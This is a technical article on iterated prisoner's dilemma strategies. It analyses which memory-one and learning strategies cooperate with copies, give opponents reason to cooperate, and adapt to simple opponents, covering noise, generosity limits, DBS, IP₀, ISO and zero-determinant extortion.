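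The proof also shows which opponents to test. An opponent that always defects never produces a DC round, so it tests the second bracket alone. An opponent that defects after mutual cooperation and cooperates after everything else never produces a DD round, so it tests the first. Akin shows that if a plan with p₁ = 1 and p₂ < 1 isn't good, at least one of these two opponents earns R or more and leaves the plan's user with less than R.

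At the standard payoffs, the familiar strategies come out as follows:

| Plan | 1 − p₂ | ⅔ of p₃ | p₄ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | Good |
| Grim | 1 | 0 | 0 | Good |
| Pavlov | 1 | 0 | 1 | Nash type, not good |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.25 | Good |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | Nash type, not good |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.40 | Neither |
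| AllC | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | Neither |

### Why holding the opponent to R is not enough

Pavlov and generous tit-for-tat with g = 1/3 are both exactly on the boundary. Against Pavlov, AllD earns 5 points and 1 point alternately, for an average of (5 + 1)/2 = 3. A cooperative opponent also earns 3, so the opponent has no reason to prefer cooperating or always defecting. But Pavlov earns 3 against the cooperative opponent and only 0.5 against AllD.

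Generous tit-for-tat gets a similar result against an opponent that alternates between cooperating and defecting. The opponent earns 5 points when it defects. When it cooperates, it earns an average of 1, because the strategy forgives the previous defection only a third of the time. The opponent again averages 3 points per round, while the strategy averages about 2.17.

These gaps are possible because the two players' combined score varies. They earn 6 points between them in a round when both cooperate, 5 when one exploits the other and 2 when both defect. An opponent who averages 3 may therefore leave the strategy with 3 or with much less. The extreme case is the plan 1, 1/3, 1, 2/3, for which both brackets in Akin's proof are zero, so every opponent averages exactly 3 against it. The plan's user averages 3 points a round against a constant cooperator but only 0.5 against AllD.

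Hutter's requirement is about the strategy's own payoff, so a plan of Nash type can fail it. If the opponent is indifferent, a minor consideration may decide what it does. For example, one that cares slightly about finishing ahead would choose AllD against Pavlov. The best reply can also leave the opponent well below R and the strategy above R, as with extortionate strategies.

Pavlov's tie depends on the payoffs. Its second inequality holds strictly whenever T + P is less than 2R, but at the standard payoffs T + P and 2R both equal 6. If T were 4.5 instead of 5, AllD would average only 2.75 against Pavlov, and Pavlov would be good.

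### What noise changes

With noise, AllD is the best reply to Pavlov. Against AllD, Pavlov cooperates in exactly half of all rounds at any noise level. AllD averages 3 points in rounds where it defects as intended and 1.5 in rounds where it cooperates by accident, which happens with probability p, so its average payoff per round is 3(1 − p) + 1.5p = 3 − 1.5p.

The best cooperative reply to Pavlov is Pavlov itself. Pavlov cooperates if the two players' last moves matched and defects if they didn't. After a mismatch, the opponent should defect too, since mutual defection gets Pavlov cooperating again. An opponent who does this and otherwise cooperates is playing Pavlov, so it earns what a copy earns, about 3 − 5p.

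| | 1% noise | 5% noise |
|---|---|---|
| AllD's payoff against Pavlov | 2.985 | 2.925 |
| Cooperative opponent's payoff against Pavlov | 2.95 | 2.78 |
| Pavlov's payoff against AllD | 0.535 | 0.675 |

Pavlov therefore fails at the standard payoffs, and Hutter also marks it as failing. At 5% noise, defecting gains the opponent only about 0.15 points a round but lowers Pavlov's score by more than 2.

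Grim's failure is more surprising because Akin's theorem classes it as good. The theorem requires a player to cooperate with probability 1 after mutual cooperation (CC), and noise lowers that probability to 1 − p. A cooperative start then has no lasting effect, and the long-run outcome depends on whether the players can return to cooperation after an error.

Once Grim starts defecting, an opponent can't end this by cooperating, because Grim keeps defecting until it cooperates by accident. At 5% noise, an opponent earns 1.10 against Grim by always cooperating and 1.16 by always defecting (AllD). The best reply is Grim's own strategy, which is to cooperate after mutual cooperation and defect otherwise. Both players then earn 1.19.

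A single cooperative move by the opponent restores tit-for-tat's cooperation. At 5% noise, the opponent's best reply is to keep cooperating and ignore tit-for-tat's accidental defections. Tit-for-tat then earns about 3.04 points a round, compared with 2.25 against its own copy, which retaliates.

Contrite tit-for-tat also passes. It isn't a memory-one strategy, so the opponent's situation has to include each player's standing, but the reasoning is similar. If the opponent defects without provocation, it gains 2 points and then loses 3 when it accepts the retaliation. Refusing to accept it only prolongs the punishment. After a slip by the strategy, the opponent can retaliate once without being punished. At low noise, the best reply is therefore to behave exactly like a contrite copy, and the strategy then scores about 3 − 2p, or 2.90 at 5% noise.

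### The limit on generosity

The two numbers in the formula for g, which goes back to *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985), correspond to two ways of exploiting the strategy. AllD earns 1 + 4g against generous tit-for-tat, which is more than the 3 earned by cooperating only if g is above 1/2. An opponent who alternates between defecting and cooperating earns (5 + 3g)/2, which is more than 3 if g is above 1/3. At g = 0.4, AllD earns 2.6 but the alternating opponent earns 3.1, so a designer who tested only AllC and AllD would not find that the strategy can be exploited.

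Those two replies would be enough in some games. Lesigang and colleagues use a simplification for additive games, in which a player's payoff is the sum of one part that depends on its own move and another that depends on the other player's move. In these games, either always cooperating or always defecting is a best reply to a strategy that responds only to the opponent's last move. The standard payoffs aren't additive, because defecting earns 2 points more than cooperating against a cooperator but only 1 point more against a defector.

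*Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe, 2024) proved a weaker simplification for any two-player prisoner's dilemma. If a strategy responds only to the opponent's past moves, the opponent can plan its reply from its own past moves alone. Against generous tit-for-tat, this leaves the opponent four deterministic replies: always cooperate, always defect, alternate, or repeat its last move.

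To find the limit with noise, suppose that the opponent cooperated in the last round and is considering defecting once and then cooperating again. The strategy will cooperate this round with probability 1 − p. Defecting gains the opponent 2 points if the strategy cooperates and 1 if it doesn't, for an average gain of 2 − p.

The cost comes in the next round. After a defection, the strategy cooperates with probability p + g(1 − 2p) instead of 1 − p, a drop of (1 − 2p)(1 − g). The strategy's cooperation is worth 3 points to the opponent if the opponent cooperates in that round, and 4 if it defects by accident, or 3 + p on average. The single defection doesn't pay as long as

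2 − p ≤ (1 − 2p)(1 − g)(3 + p),

which rearranges to

g ≤ 1 − (2 − p)/((1 − 2p)(3 + p)).

The opponent may fail to carry out the planned defection, but this reduces the expected gain and the expected loss in the same proportion. An opponent who has just defected by accident is less tempted to defect again, because the strategy is less likely to cooperate, so it is enough to check the case where the opponent has not just defected by accident.

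The limit on generosity is 0.33 without noise, 0.325 at 1% noise, 0.29 at 5% and 0.23 at 10%. Above about 22% noise it is negative, so even tit-for-tat, which has no generosity, no longer makes cooperation the best reply.

The effect at 5% noise is as follows:

| g | Strategy's payoff against a copy | Opponent's payoff if it cooperates | Opponent's payoff if it alternates | Strategy's payoff against the best reply |
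|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.81 | 2.45 | 3.04 |
| 0.1 | 2.67 | 2.82 | 2.59 | 3.03 |
| 0.25 | 2.82 | 2.84 | 2.80 | 3.01 |
| 1/3 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.91 | 2.16 |
| 0.5 | 2.90 | 2.88 | 3.14 | 2.01 |

Hutter credits generous tit-for-tat with inducing cooperation. This is right for g = 0.25 at noise levels up to about 8%, but wrong for the usual value of 1/3, which exceeds the limit whenever there is noise. Reducing the noise doesn't help, because the strategy's payoff against an alternating opponent approaches 2.17 rather than 3.

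Lowering g from 1/3 to 0.25 reduces each copy's payoff by about 0.04 points a round when two copies play each other, and raises the strategy's payoff against a best responder by about 0.85. But at g = 0.25 the opponent would lose only 0.05 points a round by alternating, so an opponent with a slightly inaccurate model might still alternate. A lower g gives the opponent a clearer reason to cooperate, but copies then take longer to recover from slips.

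### Leniency with a longer memory

A strategy that remembers more than one round can be lenient as well as generous, but similar limits apply. Glynatsi and colleagues worked them out, without noise, for the donation game, in which a player who cooperates pays a cost c to give the other a benefit b. They considered strategies that respond to the opponent's last two moves and always cooperate if both were cooperative. For the opponent to have no better reply than full cooperation, two conditions must hold:

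- After one defection in the last two rounds, the strategy's probability of cooperating must be at most 1 − c/(2b), averaged over the two possible orders of the moves.
- After two defections, it must be at most 1 − c/b.

Tit-for-two-tats fails the first condition for any values of b and c, because it always cooperates after a single defection. But a player doesn't have to give up much leniency to meet the conditions. If b is four times c, the player can still cooperate 87.5% of the time after one defection and 75% of the time after two.

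## Testing whether a strategy adapts to simple opponents

Contrite tit-for-tat cooperates with its copy and gives a well-informed opponent good reason to cooperate. Against AllC, however, it earns 3 points a round when it could earn 5. Hutter's third requirement, adaptiveness, concerns such missed payoffs. To test whether a strategy is adaptive, a designer has to choose a set of opponents, work out the highest possible payoff against each, and compare that with what the strategy earns.

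### Choosing the set of opponents

The smallest set of opponents worth testing contains only AllC and AllD, which Neill (2001) used in *Optimality Under Noise*. Hutter's minimum set contains every player who cooperates at a constant rate, including one who tosses a coin each round. AllD passes both tests perfectly, so neither set requires a strategy to learn anything.

The set of all memory-one strategies is a much harder test. The best reply is to defect against AllC, cooperate with tit-for-tat, and alternate between cooperation and defection against generous tit-for-tat with g = 0.4. To do well against all three, a strategy must find out which one it faces.

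### Measuring the shortfall

The shortfall is the best achievable long-run payoff per round against an opponent, minus the strategy's own payoff. Hutter's requirement covers every opponent in the set, so the test should use the largest shortfall rather than the average. He asks for payoffs "close to" the best but doesn't say how close, so the designer also has to choose a tolerance, such as 0.1 points per round.

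Against an opponent that cooperates with constant probability q, defecting earns 5 points with probability q and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 4q on average. Cooperating earns 2 points less than defecting if the opponent cooperates and 1 point less if it defects, or 1 + q less on average. The strategy's average shortfall per round is therefore (1 + q) times the fraction of rounds in which it cooperates.

Tit-for-tat copies the opponent, so it cooperates in a fraction q of rounds and its shortfall is q(1 + q). Against a coin-flipper, the shortfall is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so tit-for-tat earns 2.25 of a possible 3. Pavlov's shortfall against AllD is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

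These are the shortfalls without noise:

| Strategy | Against AllC (best 5) | Against a coin-flipper (best 3) | Against AllD (best 1) | Against tit-for-tat (best 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllC | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (g = 1/4) | 2 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Pavlov | 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Grim | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AllD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Each strategy falls 2 points short against at least one of these four opponents. Those that start by cooperating all fail against AllC, because nothing prompts them to defect. With even slight noise, Pavlov will sometimes defect against AllC by accident, get 5 points, and keep defecting until either player's next slip. In the long run it defects half the time, so its shortfall shrinks to about 1 point.

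Neill uses a relative score instead, with 0 for the worst achievable payoff against an opponent and 1 for the best. Tit-for-tat scores 0 against AllC, 0.5 against a coin-flipper and 1 against AllD. This makes results against different opponents easier to compare, but it doesn't show how many points separate the best payoff from the worst.

### DBS: firm rules despite noise

A strategy can reduce its shortfalls by building an opponent model during the game and playing the best reply to it. Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, describe how their program DBS does this. It estimates how the opponent responds to each of the four outcomes of a round. With the default settings in the Axelrod library, an open-source collection of strategies, it works as follows:

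1. DBS starts by assuming that the opponent plays tit-for-tat.
2. If the opponent responds to the same outcome in the same way three times in a row, DBS adopts a firm rule, such as "cooperates after CC".
3. If a later move breaks a firm rule, DBS treats it as an accident and keeps the rule. A move that fits the rule resets the count of violations. After four violations in a row, DBS concludes that the opponent has changed and begins learning new rules, using the old ones as a stopgap.
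4. For outcomes without a rule, DBS estimates a probability of cooperation from past responses. The weight of each response falls by a quarter every round.
5. DBS then picks the move with the highest expected total payoff over the next five rounds, assuming that its model of the opponent will stay correct.

The version Au and Nau entered in the 2005 competition looked 60 rounds ahead. A full tree of possibilities has more than a billion positions at 15 rounds, but the model depends only on the last outcome, so the program could work backwards from the end and store four values for each round.

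The firm rules protect DBS against clusters of accidents. At the competition's 10% noise, a 200-round game had an 84% chance of including accidents in two consecutive rounds. If both accidents followed the same outcome, they would have about 44% of the weight in a plain discounted average, enough to make a cooperative opponent look hostile. Au and Nau also entered a program that used such averages without the firm rules. It placed around 30th in three of the five runs and around 70th in the other two, while the best version of DBS came third overall.

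However, DBS never defects just to see what happens, and cooperation is the best reply to its starting model of the opponent. In a game without noise against AllC, it therefore cooperates forever and falls 2 points short, as tit-for-tat does. With noise, it learns from its own accidental defections. Three of them must go unpunished before it replaces the assumption that the opponent retaliates, which takes about 60 rounds at 5% noise and about 300 at 1%. Hutter marks DBS as adaptive to all memory-one strategies but leaves aside how reliably it learns them in practice.

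### IP₀: testing first

*The Art of War* (Lee, Harper and Fryer, 2014) took the opposite approach with IP₀. For its first ten rounds, IP₀ ignores its payoff and picks whichever move is more likely to produce an outcome that has rarely occurred. If an outcome has occurred n times and the opponent cooperated next in m of those cases, IP₀ estimates the opponent's cooperation rate after that outcome as (m + 1)/(n + 2). Three cooperations after four occurrences give an estimate of 0.67, and an outcome that has never occurred gets 0.5.

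After the tests, IP₀ searches for the four cooperation probabilities that do best against these estimates, and keeps updating them as the game goes on. Copies of IP₀ also use the unusual pattern of moves in the test phase as a handshake to recognise each other.

Lee and colleagues measured how often a single newcomer took over a population of 99 other players at 5% noise. Against AllC players, IP₀ took over 58 times as often as it would have by chance, and AllD, which exploits AllC from the first move, did so 59 times as often. Against tit-for-tat players, IP₀ took over at 44 times the chance rate and AllC at 49 times. They attribute IP₀'s slightly lower rate against AllC to its test phase, and they think the tests may also hurt it against tit-for-tat.

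The published version of IP₀ maximises its long-run payoff, as Hutter describes, only approximately and only when it is rare in a large population. It maximises a weighted difference between its own score and its opponent's. If there is one copy among 100 players, the opponent's score gets about 1% of the weight. If half the players are copies, or if there are only two players, the two scores count equally. Against tit-for-tat at 5% noise, always defecting earns 1.33 points a round and a lead of about 0.2, while always cooperating earns 2.81 but trails by about 0.2. A player maximising its lead would therefore defect and earn about 1.5 points a round less than by cooperating. A designer who wants adaptiveness in Hutter's sense should keep IP₀'s way of learning but replace its goal.

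### ISO: four rates and an exact calculation

Hutter's own modelling strategy, ISO (Infinite Sum Optimizer), is simpler than DBS. It estimates how often the opponent cooperates after each of the four outcomes by averaging past responses, with a discount factor of 0.99 so that recent behaviour counts more. Each average starts with one made-up response, the one tit-for-tat would give. ISO then raises any rate below p to p and lowers any rate above 1 − p to 1 − p, because noise makes more extreme rates impossible.

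To evaluate a possible plan for its own play, ISO adjusts the plan's four probabilities for noise and combines them with the opponent's estimated rates. This gives a transition matrix M, a table of the same kind as the one for two copies of Pavlov. The plan's value is

U = (1 − γ) s₀ᵀ M (I − γM)⁻¹ u.

Here u lists the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, s₀ marks the current outcome, I is the identity matrix, and γ is 0.99. The formula gives a weighted average of the expected payoffs in all future rounds, with each round counting 1% less than the one before. ISO looks for the plan with the highest value. It starts with a probability of 1/2 after every outcome and makes 50 small improvements with Adam, a standard optimisation method.

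The following example shows one update at 5% noise. ISO is playing AllC, and both have cooperated for several rounds. ISO then defects by accident, and in the next round both cooperate again. ISO had no real evidence about how the opponent responds to being exploited, only the assumed defection. It now has one defection and one cooperation, so its estimate rises from 0.05 to about 0.5:

| Outcome (ISO's move first) | Estimated cooperation before | Estimated cooperation after |
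|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| CD | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| DC | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| DD | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Consider the plan of alternating, which means defecting after its own cooperation and cooperating after its own defection. With noise, ISO's chance of cooperating is 0.05 after CC or CD and 0.95 after DC or DD. Multiplying these by the opponent's new rates gives the matrix M:

| Last round | to CC | to CD | to DC | to DD |
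|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | 0.0475 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.0475 |
| **CD** | 0.0475 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.0475 |
| **DC** | 0.4750 | 0.4750 | 0.0250 | 0.0250 |
| **DD** | 0.0475 | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 |

The expected payoff in the next round is the sum of each row's entries multiplied by 3, 0, 5 and 1. It comes to 4.70 after CC or CD, 1.58 after DC and 0.20 after DD. In the long run, half of all rounds follow CC or CD, about 46% follow DC and about 4% follow DD, for an average of 3.09. The next round counts most in the formula, and it follows CC, so the discounted value is slightly higher:

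| Plan | Value before the update | Value after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2.81 | 2.87 |
| Alternate | 2.46 | 3.10 |
| Always defect | 1.36 | 1.66 |

A single unpunished slip therefore makes alternating the best plan. Each time ISO defects and AllC cooperates in the next round, the estimate for DC rises. After four such cooperations it reaches 0.8, and the best plan is then to defect except after mutual defection. ISO could reach that point within about six more rounds, much sooner than DBS.

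However, ISO can easily misjudge an opponent. Generous tit-for-tat with g = 1/4 also cooperates after 27.5% of defections at this noise level. If it cooperates after ISO's first slip, ISO will start alternating against a player it should cooperate with. DBS would make the corresponding mistake after its first three slips only if the opponent cooperated after all three, which has a probability of about 2%.

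### What learning costs

The ten test rounds of a program like IP₀ lower its average score only slightly in a long game if the opponent forgives. If the program averages 2.25 points in those rounds against tit-for-tat instead of 3, it loses 7.5 points in total, which is about 0.02 a round in a 400-round game but nearly 0.4 a round in a 20-round game.

A program that doesn't test its opponent has to rely on accidents caused by noise, which provide little evidence. If both players try to cooperate for 400 rounds at 5% noise, DC occurs about 19 times and DD about once. At 1% noise, DC occurs about four times, and most games never reach DD. Discounting older rounds reduces the evidence further. If each round counts 1% less than the next, ISO's estimates rest on the equivalent of about 100 rounds, which contain about five cases of DC at 5% noise.

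Au and Nau nevertheless decided against tests, which they call "a high-risk, low-payoff business". Many opponents adapt too, so a test may spoil a good relationship, and games are usually too short to learn a complicated strategy completely. Other strategies fall between ten rounds of tests and none. Au and Nau describe a program by Hingston and Kendall that deliberately randomised 1% of its moves, and *PREDICTOR*, the strategy in *A Predictive Strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2020), uses a brief exploration phase.

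More data doesn't help if the model has the wrong form. A four-outcome model doesn't distinguish whether tit-for-two-tats has just faced one defection or two in a row. In an eight-round example, Au and Nau's model estimates that tit-for-two-tats cooperates two-thirds of the time after being exploited. The estimate also depends on how the modelling program plays. If the program alternates between cooperating and defecting, tit-for-two-tats cooperates after each defection, and the model may predict that constant defection would earn 5 points a round. Without noise, constant defection actually earns 5 points in each of the first two rounds and 1 point in every later round.

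Some programs use more flexible models. *Exploiting Evolutionary Modeling to Prevail in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Tournaments* (Gaudesi, Piccolo and colleagues, 2016) introduces Tages, which models the opponent as a small network of states, each with its own move. The same move by Tages can lead to more than one state, which allows for uncertainty. An evolutionary algorithm revises the network during the game, and Tages usually picks its next move by simulating every possible sequence of its own next few moves. Its predictions were right more than 90% of the time against most opponents. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a memory-one model and checking whether the data require a longer memory, but leave this to future work.

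A program can also adapt without any model. The Adaptor strategy in *Simple Adaptive Strategy Wins the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Hauert and Stenull, 2002) keeps a single number that starts at 0 and changes with each payoff. It cooperates while the number is between −1 and 1. In the version evolved for short games, exploiting the opponent adds about 0.99, being exploited subtracts about 1.00, and mutual cooperation changes nothing. Adaptor therefore starts defecting against AllD after being exploited once, but starts defecting against AllC only after two accidental defections. In games averaging ten rounds at 1% noise, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, it earned 0.92 per round against AllD, close to the 1.02 that AllD earns against itself. Against AllC it earned 2.99, while AllD earned 3.96.

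### Why no strategy can adapt to everyone

Axelrod used AllD and Grim to show that no strategy is best against every opponent. Neill's proof uses AllC in place of AllD. His paper considers only fixed rules, but the proof also applies to programs that learn. AllC and Grim both cooperate until their opponent defects, so a program can tell them apart only by defecting, after which Grim defects in every remaining round.

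In a long game at the standard payoffs, a player loses 2 points a round by testing Grim and misses out on 2 points a round by not testing AllC. If it tests with probability t, its expected shortfall per round is 2t against Grim and 2(1 − t) against AllC. Testing with probability 1/2 keeps its worst-case shortfall as low as possible, at 1 point a round against either opponent. If it has some idea of who its opponents are, it should test when AllC is more likely than Grim.

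Noise makes this less of an obstacle to Hutter's requirement, which concerns long-run payoffs. Against the four-number version of Grim, an early test has no effect on the long-run average. The version with a permanent memory never returns to cooperation, but an accidental defection by the player would eventually have triggered it anyway, so the test only makes cooperation break down sooner. In a game of a few hundred rounds with low noise, this can still lose the player many points.

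Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, studied adaptive partners that never hold a permanent grudge. If a learner commits to a given action from then on, its long-run payoff against such a partner is the same whatever it did before. Even so, they proved that no learning method can guarantee doing as well against every such partner as the best single action would have done.

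Their proof uses a game in which two players each choose one of N actions and score 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For any learner, they construct a partner that defeats it:

- If the learner eventually settles on one action, the partner plays at random until the learner has probably settled. From then on it rewards only one action, which it has chosen because the learner was unlikely to settle on it.
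- If the learner never stops switching, the partner predicts how long it will stay with each action and starts matching that action only after the learner has probably moved on.

With ten actions, the learner loses nearly 0.8 points a round in the first case and nearly 0.9 in the second. For learners that may do either, the guaranteed loss is about 0.32.

A similar opponent in the prisoner's dilemma might defect until the other player has cooperated 50 times in a row, and then cooperate until it meets a defection. Without noise, a player that wins it over loses 50 points compared with constant defection, then gains 2 extra points a round and makes up the loss after another 25 rounds. But a learner that tries cooperation for only ten rounds earns nothing from it and will mistake the opponent for AllD. Loftin and Oliehoek's partners are harder still, because they can keep lengthening the wait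 as the game goes on.

The theorem applies only to games with at least three actions, so it doesn't directly cover the prisoner's dilemma. The partner in the general case may also be impossible to program, and Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a programmable learner could succeed against all programmable partners of this kind. They also point out that some learning methods have guarantees for partners who reveal the long-run payoff of each plan within a fixed time. Memory-one opponents with noise meet this condition, since the effect of any past round fades at a steady rate. This is a good reason for Hutter to require adaptiveness only towards simple opponents. Powers and Shoham's targeted optimality is similarly limited to a chosen set of opponents.

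### Whether good play includes exploiting AllC

Hutter's reason for exploiting AllC is simply that a strategy should earn as much as possible. Neill adds two more reasons, success in tournaments and stability. He designed a family of strategies called Firm Pavlov, which resemble contrite tit-for-tat but keep defecting after an unprovoked defection that the opponent doesn't punish. In tournaments of 63 strategies, they generally outscored matching strategies without this feature. Exploiting AllC also adds stability because it keeps AllC from spreading. In a population of tit-for-tat players, AllC does as well as everyone else and can spread by chance, which then lets defectors back in.

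However, Neill found that the advantage of exploiting cooperators depends on who else is playing. When he let a Firm Pavlov strategy evolve in small steps among near-copies of itself, it gradually stopped exploiting cooperators. He concluded that exploitation brings no evolutionary advantage when all the strategies are similar enough. Au and Nau reject exploitation as an aim. They wanted DBS to cooperate with other players, so they saw no need to look for weaknesses in an opponent who was already cooperating.

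A designer who wanted the two players' highest combined score would cooperate with both AllC and AllD. Switching from cooperation to defection lowers that score from 6 to 5 against AllC and from 5 to 2 against AllD. The case for cooperating only with AllC therefore has to rest on fairness, the idea that a player who has always cooperated deserves cooperation in return.

Designers who accept that argument can exclude any player who cooperates in more than, say, 90% of rounds regardless of what happens, and still require near-optimal play against everyone else. By the shortfall formula, a strategy that always cooperates with the excluded players scores between 1.9 and 2 points a round less than the best possible.

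## Where the three requirements conflict

Some opponents make cooperation worthwhile but keep most of the benefit for themselves. A program that always plays the best reply will cooperate and let them keep it, so adapting can conflict with inducing cooperation.

### Zero-determinant strategies

*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that a memory-one player can force a straight-line relationship between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the opponent does. Press and Dyson called these strategies *zero-determinant* because the player chooses the four probabilities so that a certain determinant equals zero. Some of them fix the opponent's payoff at a chosen value between P and R. For example, the plan 1, 1/3, 1, 2/3 holds every opponent to exactly 3.

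Others are extortionate. A player's *gain* is its average payoff minus the 1 point it would get from mutual defection. For any factor χ above 1, an extortioner can make its own gain χ times its opponent's. Press and Dyson's example for χ = 3 is the strategy 11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0.

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give a proof that needs no determinants. Like the proof of Akin's theorem, it relies on the fact that over a long game a player switches from cooperation to defection about as often as it switches back. Let w, x, y and z be the long-run shares of CC, CD, DC and DD, with the extortioner's move first. The extortioner switches to defection with probability 2/13 after CC and 1/2 after CD. It switches back with probability 7/26 after DC and never after DD. Therefore

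(2/13)w + (1/2)x = (7/26)y, or 4w + 13x = 7y.

The extortioner's gain is 2w − x + 4y, and the opponent's is 2w + 4x − y. Subtracting three times the opponent's gain from the extortioner's gives −4w − 13x + 7y, which is zero. The extortioner's gain is therefore always three times the opponent's.

The opponent can't raise its own payoff without raising the extortioner's by three times as much:

| Opponent's play | Opponent's payoff | Extortioner's payoff |
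|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 21/11 = 1.91 | 41/11 = 3.73 |
| Alternate | 1.54 | 2.62 |
| Toss a coin | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Pavlov | 1.45 | 2.36 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 |

The opponent's best reply is to always cooperate. Since the four shares add up to 1, the equation above implies that 11w + 20x + 7z = 7, and the opponent's gain is (10w + 15x)/7. If the opponent always cooperates, x and z are zero and w is 7/11, so it gains 10/11. It could gain at most 3/4 from CD rounds alone.

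For other values of χ, when the opponent always cooperates, the extortioner earns (2 + 13χ)/(2 + 3χ) and the opponent earns (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ). As χ grows, these payoffs approach 13/3 and 1, so an extortioner with a very large χ gives its opponent almost no reason to cooperate. At χ = 1 both players earn 3, and tit-for-tat is one of the strategies that enforce equal payoffs.

### Why a fully adaptive strategy can't induce cooperation

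If a program plays the best reply to every memory-one strategy, an opponent who knows this can play the strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) and wait for the program to cooperate fully. The opponent then earns 3.73 and the program 1.91. If the opponent has a better strategy, it earns more than 3.73, and the program gets less than 2.27 because the two can't earn more than 6 between them. In both cases the program earns well below 3, however rare errors are, so it does not induce cooperation.

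Hutter concludes that no strategy can have both properties. A designer can at most ask for a strategy that is self-cooperating, cooperation-inducing, and adaptive to all memory-one strategies that are not extortionate. His definition of extortion is broader than Press and Dyson's because it covers any strategy that earns more than R when its opponent plays the best reply, whether or not the payoffs lie on a straight line.

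The program can make extortion unprofitable while giving up little. It only has to keep the extortioner's payoff below 3, so the extortioner's gain must be below 2. With χ = 3, the program's own gain must then be below 2/3, so it earns just under 1.67 points a round instead of 1.91, a loss of about 0.24. For Press and Dyson's extortioners, this loss is 4(χ − 1)/(χ(2 + 3χ)), which never exceeds about 0.25. A designer could therefore escape the conflict with these extortioners if a shortfall of 0.3 points counts as "close to" the best payoff, but not if only 0.1 points is allowed.

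### How noise weakens extortion

Hutter mentions that noise makes extortion harder. Errors blur the extortioner's responses, so the opponent's moves have less influence on what the extortioner does next. For the same four probabilities, the effect is small at first:

| Noise | Opponent's best reply | Opponent's payoff | Extortioner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Always cooperate | 1.91 | 3.73 |
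| 1% | Always cooperate | 1.89 | 3.72 |
| 5% | Always cooperate | 1.81 | 3.67 |
| 10% | Defect after mutual cooperation, otherwise cooperate | 1.83 | 3.12 |

Full cooperation stops being the best reply at just under 6% noise. But even at 10% noise, the extortioner earns more than the 2.89 that two AllC players would each get.

Noise also makes it possible for an extortioner to score less than its opponent. Without noise, an extortioner never cooperates after mutual defection, so AllD can only tie with it. With 5% noise, the extortioner sometimes cooperates by accident after mutual defection, and AllD earns 1.40 while the extortioner earns 1.08.

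### Extortioners and adaptive programs against their own copies

An extortioner also fails to cooperate with a copy of itself. Each copy's gain must be three times the other's, but two copies earn the same on average, so both gains must be zero and each copy earns 1 point. Noise raises this slightly, to 1.12 points at 1% noise and 1.46 at 5%.

The same is true under Hutter's broader definition. The best reply to an extortionate strategy leaves the strategy with more than 3 and the responder with less than 3. A copy can't earn more than the best reply, so it also earns less than 3.

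A program can avoid this problem by extorting only some of its opponents. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2019), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, measured how closely 204 strategies followed the extortion equations in actual play. The highest scorers cooperated with one another and extorted only weaker strategies. An unconditional extortioner with χ = 2 won 85% of its matches but ranked 200th by score.

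Adaptive programs such as DBS end up defecting against their copies for a different reason. Each exploits the other's initial forgiveness. Suppose two copies start by cooperating in 95% of rounds regardless of what the other does. Each calculates that, at 5% noise, it would score about 4.7 points a round by defecting and 2.95 by cooperating. Both switch to defection and score 1.15. Each program chose the best reply to its model of the other player, but that model treated the other's behavior as fixed.

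McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, found the same problem in learners that try small changes to their strategies and keep those that raise their own payoff. They simulated 100,000 pairs of these learners, starting with random memory-one strategies, in a game where cooperating lowered a player's own payoff by 1 and raised the other player's by 2. Only about 6% of pairs ended in mutual cooperation, and most ended in mutual defection.

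Most pairs cooperated when one learner followed a different rule. When the two payoffs were nearly equal, this learner favoured changes that raised their total, and when the payoffs diverged, it favoured changes that narrowed the gap. Starting from mutual defection, it sometimes cooperated at a loss until it found a strategy that gave its selfish partner a reason to cooperate.

This third conflict is therefore a practical difficulty rather than an impossibility. IP₀, for example, combines adaptiveness with self-cooperation by using a handshake.

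### Whether to accept an extortioner's terms

Refusing to cooperate with an extortioner gains nothing if she will never change her strategy. Press and Dyson call resistance futile when she has fixed her strategy and "gone to lunch". But they compare the game to an ultimatum game when she is watching and may change her strategy. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other can reject the offer, which leaves both worse off.

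With χ = 3, a player who always defects rather than accept extortion loses 0.91 points a round, and the extortioner loses 2.73. If the extortioner eventually gives in and both cooperate fully, the player earns 3 points a round, 1.09 more than the 1.91 from accepting. The player then needs fifty rounds of full cooperation to recover the points lost in sixty rounds of refusal. Against a milder extortioner with χ = 1.1, the player loses 1.89 points a round by refusing and would gain only 0.11 more from full cooperation than from accepting, so recovering the points lost in sixty rounds would take about a thousand rounds.

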